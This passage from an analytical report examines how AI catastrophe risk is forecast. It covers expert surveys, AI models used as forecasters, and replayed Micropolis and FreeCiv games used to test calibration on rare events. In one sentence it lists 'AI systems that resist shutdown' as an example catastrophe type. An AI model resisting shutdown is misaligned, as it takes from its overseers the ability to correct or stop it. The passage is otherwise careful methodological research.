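If such an event happens, it will reveal little about the catastrophe. Any AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also meet the smaller threshold, so the experts' medians, read as one person's beliefs, split the 2% into two parts:

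2% = 62% × 3.2%

The smaller event would test the experts' 62%, but not the 3.2% chance that a world with such an event also has a catastrophe by 2050. A forecaster who gave 62% to the smaller event and one in a million to the catastrophe would get the same score as the experts. The result would also be weak evidence of who forecasts small events well. If the event happens, it favours the experts over the public, who said 35%, by odds of only 1.8 to 1.

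An early event could still change the probability of a catastrophe, but forecasters disagree about the direction. The LEAP medians imply about a 15.5% chance of the smaller event by 2031. The table shows how a 2% probability of catastrophe by 2050 should change depending on how common such early events are in futures that end in catastrophe.

| Early events in futures that end in catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe if one happens by 2031 | If none happens by 2031 |
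|---|---|---|
| Three times as common as in all futures | 6% | 1.3% |
| Equally common | 2% | 2% |
| Half as common | 1% | 2.2% |

Someone who thinks a deadly accident shows that AI companies have lost control would choose the top row, while panelists who expect warning events to trigger protective rules would choose the bottom row. Until people agree on the row, the same accident can make one person more worried and another less worried.

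The kind of accident also affects how much forecasters can learn from it about other AI risks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panelists most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. A faulty control system that blacked out a region and killed 60 hospital patients would settle the question as yes, but it would be weak evidence about engineered pandemics or AI systems that resist shutdown.

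Organisers could choose better warning events, but they must trade off how likely an event is against how much it would change the long-run risk. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction, but its probability is perhaps below one in 100,000, so forecasters would almost certainly learn nothing from a question about it. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people has perhaps a 1% to 10% chance, but would hardly change the long-run risk. Karger and colleagues recommend using several events between these extremes, each related to the final outcome but not to one another. For AI, the 2023 search for cruxes found few such events, and the best ones closed only about a twentieth of the gap between sceptics and worriers.

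An organiser could pay for the 62% forecast when it settles and use reciprocal scoring for the 3.2% forecast. But the 3.2% forecast accounts for the difference between a 2% risk and a one-in-a-million risk, and the prize for it would depend entirely on what other forecasters think.

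## Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to rare ones

Superforecasters who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe earned their reputations on questions about elections and commodity prices, and AI models have begun to earn theirs on similar questions. Organisers can't yet score the catastrophe forecasts themselves, so the main reason to believe them is that skill on ordinary questions might carry over to rare ones. Researchers have only recently started to test whether it does.

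### What the XPT has settled so far

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 shorter-range XPT questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. If one group had clearly won, its long-range forecasts would have deserved more weight, but the tie gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI or the experts' 3%.

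The two groups did differ on AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH by June 2025 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
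| Best AI score on MMLU by June 2025 | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY by June 2025 | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That overstates the evidence, because all four outcomes share a cause, faster AI progress than people expected in 2022. If the four rows count as a single surprise, the odds are between 2 and 4 to 1.

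The Olympiad result is the closest the tournament comes to testing a low probability. The superforecasters' 2.3% could have been well calibrated even though the event happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 43 independent events should expect about one of them to occur, and this question stands out because its event did. An expert who was right about the Olympiad could also still be wrong about extinction, because the Olympiad question was about AI's capabilities, and the two groups disagreed much less about those than about AI's effects on humanity.

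The questions on catastrophe have deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100, so none has resolved. The forecasts for 2030 were so low that if no catastrophe happens by then, their scores will barely differ.

### AI models as forecasters

Some of the newest catastrophe forecasts come from AI models, including those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The Institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many public benchmarks, with only one model per family. In September 2026 these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale.

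The headline figure is the unweighted median, which with four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so one outlying model can't move it far. For 2050, the lowest forecast was Opus 5's 1.5%. The median was 6% and the highest forecast was 7.5%, so the other three models all gave at least 4.5%. The median doesn't protect against an error that most of the models share, and all four come from two companies.

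AIRO also gives a 0.01% probability of a catastrophe caused by AI in the next 12 months. Its forecast of 0.47% by the end of 2030 implies that the risk will average about 0.14% a year after those 12 months, fourteen times as high. Between 2030 and 2050 the average is about 0.28% a year. This rise suggests that the forecasts attribute the danger to systems that don't exist yet. The 12-month forecast can be scored in September 2027, but a year without a catastrophe would be almost as likely if the true risk were ten times higher.

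The institute's main evidence for trusting these numbers is its own test, ForecastBench, which continually generates new questions about real events and scores AI models alongside human forecasters. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on this test. The institute's project page makes a slightly weaker claim, that the most capable models "now approach" superforecaster accuracy.

An AI forecaster's apparent skill depends on the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a purpose-built system that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2025. On a harder set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the same system did worse than the market consensus, but a combination of the two did better than the consensus alone.

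Parity on ForecastBench is an impressive result about ordinary questions, but each question there resolves only once, so it says little about rare events.

### A city that researchers can replay

Karger and three co-authors avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by replaying computer games. For rare events they mainly used Micropolis, the open-source release of the original SimCity. They ran 15 of the game's built-in cities with no mayor, so nobody built or demolished anything, and left random disasters switched on. They paused each city after 20 and 30 game years, each time writing a report on its current state, history and disasters so far. From each pause they replayed the next ten years 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities.

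Twenty-four AI models read the reports, and each gave probabilities for 3,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a nuclear meltdown would happen within three years or two separate floods within ten. For 940 of the questions, the true probability was above zero and no higher than 5%, with an average of 1.5%. Each model's average forecast on these questions was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%, or 3 to 20 times the true average.

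The researchers measured each forecast's excess score, the part of the expected loss that comes from getting the probability wrong. They used the Brier version for ordinary questions, which had true probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the log version, in bits, for rare ones. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Ordinary questions (Brier) | Rare events (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time (50% for ordinary, 5% for rare) | 0.120 | 0.035 |
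| GPT-5.5 | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| Claude Fable | 0.052 | 0.084 |
| Base rate from the other cities | 0.071 | 0.124 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.068 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.135 | 0.599 |

GPT-5.5 had the best score on rare events, about the same as a forecaster would get by giving 7% to an event with a 1.5% chance. None of the 24 models beat a forecaster who always says 5%. Sixteen beat the base rate, which is the average probability for the same question over the same number of years in the other 14 cities.

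Skill did carry over in this game. Models that scored better on ordinary questions tended to score better on rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.76. More capable models, as measured by the Epoch index, also scored better on the rare events (correlation 0.75) and overshot less.

Knowing how the game Micropolis works seems to have helped the models less on rare events than on ordinary questions. The models judged 206 true-or-false statements about the game, such as which disasters exist and how population growth works. Models that knew more made better forecasts on ordinary questions, with a correlation of 0.59 after controlling for general capability. For rare events the same correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence, because Claude Fable both wrote the statements and got the highest score, but it is consistent with the models understanding the city and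 having trouble choosing a number for rare events.

### How the prompt changed the size of the error

In a side experiment, eight of the models answered questions about the same five cities, with 1 to 100 questions in each prompt. Their forecasts of rare events were too high by an average of 15.1 percentage points with one question per prompt, 9.6 points with four, and 7.2 points with 50, the setting in the main test.

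GPT-5 Mini had a higher loss on prompts with a single question partly because it copied a sample answer. The prompt illustrated the answer format with two sample answers, 0.65 and 0.03, and the model replied with exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of single-question prompts and 1.9% of two-question prompts. Dropping every answer of 0.65 cut the average loss on single questions from 0.241 bits to 0.208, compared with 0.100 for prompts with 50 questions, so copying explains some of the difference but not most of it.

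The rest may resemble what happened in the XPT surveys, where the public's answers fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands when a list of reference events came with a new answer format. A model that sees 50 possible disasters at once can compare them with each other. But lower answers aren't necessarily better. When the researchers also put many questions in one prompt in a second game, the models gave lower probabilities for all three kinds of event, which reduced the loss on rare events from 0.556 bits to 0.332 but worsened the scores for ordinary and near-certain events.

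The wording of the Micropolis prompt may matter too. The researchers told the models they would be judged by the Brier score, under which saying 10% for a 1.5% event adds only 0.007 to the expected penalty. They haven't tested whether models answer differently when the prompt names a harsher rule. They also set the models to their lowest level of reasoning wherever they could, and AIRO's models do their own research, so the 3-to-20-fold overshoot isn't a measurement of AIRO.

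### Why choosing rare events makes forecasters look alarmist

Some of the overshoot comes from how the researchers picked the questions. Suppose 100 cities look identical in their reports, but because of details missing from the reports, half have a 1% chance of a meltdown and half have a 19% chance. The best possible forecast is 10% for every city, and it is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher keeps only the cities where the true probability is at most 5%, the 50 that remain all have a 1% chance, and a forecaster who said 10% appears to exaggerate tenfold. Keeping the other 50 instead would make the same forecaster appear to underestimate by almost half.

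Any forecaster who doesn't know the true probability of a rare event will overestimate it on average, and the problem gets worse as events get rarer. If the true probability is 1.5%, an estimate can be at most 1.5 percentage points too low but up to 98.5 points too high, so the average of many honest estimates is above the true probability.

The effect can be large. On the second game's 300 rare events, which had an average true probability of 2%, the models' forecasts averaged 21%. The base rate, calculated mechanically from the other games, averaged 17%, so most of the overestimate could arise without any fear of catastrophe.

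The rule of always forecasting 5% had an unfair advantage for the same reason. Whoever chose it knew that every question in the set had a true probability of 5% or less, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. Losing to the rule therefore doesn't show that a forecaster lacks skill.

Selection can't explain everything, since the batching experiment used the same questions at every prompt size and the average error still halved. A cleaner test of bias would select questions using only information available to the forecaster. It would take those of the 3,000 questions where a model's forecast is below 5% and compare the average forecast with the average true probability.

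The overshoot in Micropolis doesn't justify lowering AIRO's 6% estimate for 2050. Even the most restrained models in Micropolis overstated rare events about threefold, and dividing AIRO's estimate by three would give 2%, exactly the LEAP experts' median. But that correction holds only for events whose true probability is known to be at most 5%, and whether an AI catastrophe is such an event is in dispute. If its true probability were 20%, models like these might well be understating it.

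### A game where ordinary skill pointed the wrong way

The second game was FreeCiv, an open-source relative of the strategy game Civilization in which five computer-run civilisations compete on one map. The researchers played eight games to turn 60, then replayed each one 1,000 times to turn 210, and asked about wars, captured cities, inventions and changes of government.

In this comparison of 24 models, those that ranked higher on ordinary questions tended to rank lower on rare ones (correlation −0.70). Claude Sonnet 5 came first on rare events and 22nd on ordinary questions. Gemini 3 Flash came first on ordinary questions and 18th on rare events. GPT-5 Nano came second on rare events and last on 50 events that were almost certain to happen.

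This happened because the models could hardly tell more likely events from less likely ones. Their forecasts for ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. When forecasters discriminate this poorly, their scores on rare events mostly reflect how low their forecasts are in general. GPT-5 Nano's low forecasts score well when no catastrophe happens, but they would give little warning of one. This is the main danger in choosing forecasters of catastrophe by their record on rare events alone, and a reason to check their record on likely events as well.

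Skill on ordinary questions therefore carried over to rare ones in one simulated world but not in another. The difference may be how much a forecaster could learn from the report. A Micropolis city left alone mostly continues as it was, while five civilisations at war don't. Forecasting AI catastrophe seems more like forecasting the war.

ForecastBench scores were a poor guide to skill with rare events. Among the 17 of 24 models that had a score, its correlation with performance on rare events was 0.45 in Micropolis and 0.12 in FreeCiv, and chance could explain both. After controlling for general capability, the researchers found no sign that the score helped predict that performance. They could have missed a real relationship, because the scores ranged only from 54.6 to 61.1 and several of the strongest models had none. Parity in July 2026 is still weak evidence that AIRO's models can tell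 a 0.5% risk from a 5% one.

FreeCiv also bears on AIRO's conditional forecasts. AIRO's models estimate the risk again, assuming that AI capabilities in six months will be higher than expected, at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. This raises their forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. In FreeCiv, the researchers revealed one fact about the following 30 turns, such as that two civilisations had gone to war, and asked the question again. The models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time when the fact mattered. But they moved by an average of 17 percentage points when the true probabilities moved by 7, and their revised forecasts were on average no more accurate than the originals. By analogy, AIRO's models are probably right that faster progress means more risk, but the factor of 1.42 is much less reliable.

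Human forecasters could take the same test. In 2017 the US intelligence research agency IARPA proposed a similar one, in which forecasters would read reports of Civilization games played by computers and organisers would rerun the games to score the forecasts. The Micropolis questions fit into 60 prompts of 50 questions each, so 60 superforecasters could cover the full set by answering one prompt each, and organisers could score their answers the same day. This would directly measure human skill on one-in-a-hundred events without waiting for 2050.

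### When growth stops

A forecaster can also be good at yes-or-no questions and bad at the extremes of a quantity. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities whose growth accelerates and may then reverse. They asked 28 models for five quantiles on an earlier set of FreeCiv questions, about quantities such as a civilisation's treasury and territory. For the most distant forecasts, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.42 by CRPS, which scores the whole range of outcomes, but +0.45 on the yes-or-no questions, scored by Brier.

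They then looked for the cause in a simpler case, simulating 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure cut transmission. They showed the models 60 steps of the growth as bare numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models again did worse (−0.62). In a control series that grew in a straight line and then crashed, more capable models did better (+0.61), so crashes alone did not explain the result. The stronger models identified the exponential curve and extrapolated it, which raised their 90% quantile enormously while their 10% quantile did not change.

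A yes-or-no score can miss differences between forecasts of extreme outcomes. Suppose an outbreak has reached 1,000 cases a week, and two forecasters both give a 50% chance that weekly cases will exceed 1,000 in three months. One puts her 90% quantile at 5,000 and the other puts his at 100,000. The outbreak fades to 200 cases a week. Their Brier scores are identical, but the quantile score penalizes each forecaster a tenth of a point for every case by which the 90% quantile was too high, so she loses 480 points and he loses 9,980.

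The pattern also appeared in real data on Covid-19 cases in 60 countries, American house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation. Telling the models the country and start date reversed the pattern for Covid-19. Naming the crisis made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tests when asked directly. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, its responses included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and its medians were about seven million times too high.

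Merrill and colleagues' results, published in May 2026, suggested that the models' upper quantiles were too high, but *ForecastBench-Sim* reported in November that they were too low. Outcomes should exceed a correct 75% quantile at most a quarter of the time. They exceeded the models' 75% quantile 55.8% of the time in FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, and 82.3% of the time in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead for measles in American states between 1928 and 1962. Both papers used the same 1,339 measles seasons.

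Both findings can be true, because one counts how often forecasts are too low and the other adds up the loss from every error. Suppose a model forecasts ten measles seasons. In eight, it puts its 90% quantile at 500 cases and the outcome is 800, for a loss of 270 points each time. In the other two, it follows the curve up to 100,000 and the outcome is 200, for a loss of 9,980 points each time. The quantile is too low in eight of the ten seasons, but the two overshoots account for 90% of the total loss. Merrill and colleagues describe a similar pattern, with the loss concentrated in routine seasons where the 90% quantile was far above a low outcome. The two papers also make different comparisons, since the November figures describe the average model and the May correlations compare stronger models with weaker ones. This reconciliation is an inference from the two sets of results, and nobody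 has tested it by scoring the same forecasts both ways.

The reversal with capability did not reappear in the later FreeCiv test, where more capable models had better CRPS at every distance. This is probably because the questions had changed. Most of the new ones asked for running totals, which can't fall, such as the number of cities captured or wonders completed.

Harm from AI could grow exponentially until people respond. For example, losses from AI-assisted fraud could double every year until banks or legislators act. AIRO's questions cover harm at fixed levels of severity, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. A score at one level wouldn't reveal that a model was forecasting losses a thousand times larger than anything plausible. Scores at several levels, including very high ones, would be more likely to reveal this.

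### Testing on stand-ins

When nobody can observe the answer to a question, researchers can test forecasters on a similar quantity that they can observe. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, did this for panels of AI models that imitate a Delphi study, each with five simulated experts from different backgrounds. The panels were meant to estimate quantities with no answer to look up, such as the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds. Lorenz and Fritz proposed that any reliable estimator should be accurate on comparable quantities with known answers, and that its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence.

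The first test used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for AI agents. Each result was hidden in turn, and the panel estimated it from the rest. For the two most advanced models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the average of the other agents as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

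The second test removed the names of the agents and the benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks, the correlation fell from above 0.9 to below zero, so the panels had been relying on what they knew about particular agents. Using that knowledge was sensible here, but forecasters have no equivalent for an AI catastrophe, because there is no list of earlier AI catastrophes with one entry hidden.

The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, including the one by Murray and colleagues. The largest disagreements came in long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. One disagreement, in a study of ransomware, came from an ambiguous question. The estimates became consistent once Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, a check that would have taken months with a human panel.

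These are good tests of whether a model can use evidence, but the stand-ins were ordinary quantities, and most of the answers fell between values the panel had already seen. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent on the list. The simulated experts were also overconfident, since their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. An average error of five percentage points is small for an agent that solves 40% of its tasks, but the same error could make an estimate of AIRO's 0.47% risk by 2030 more than ten times too high.
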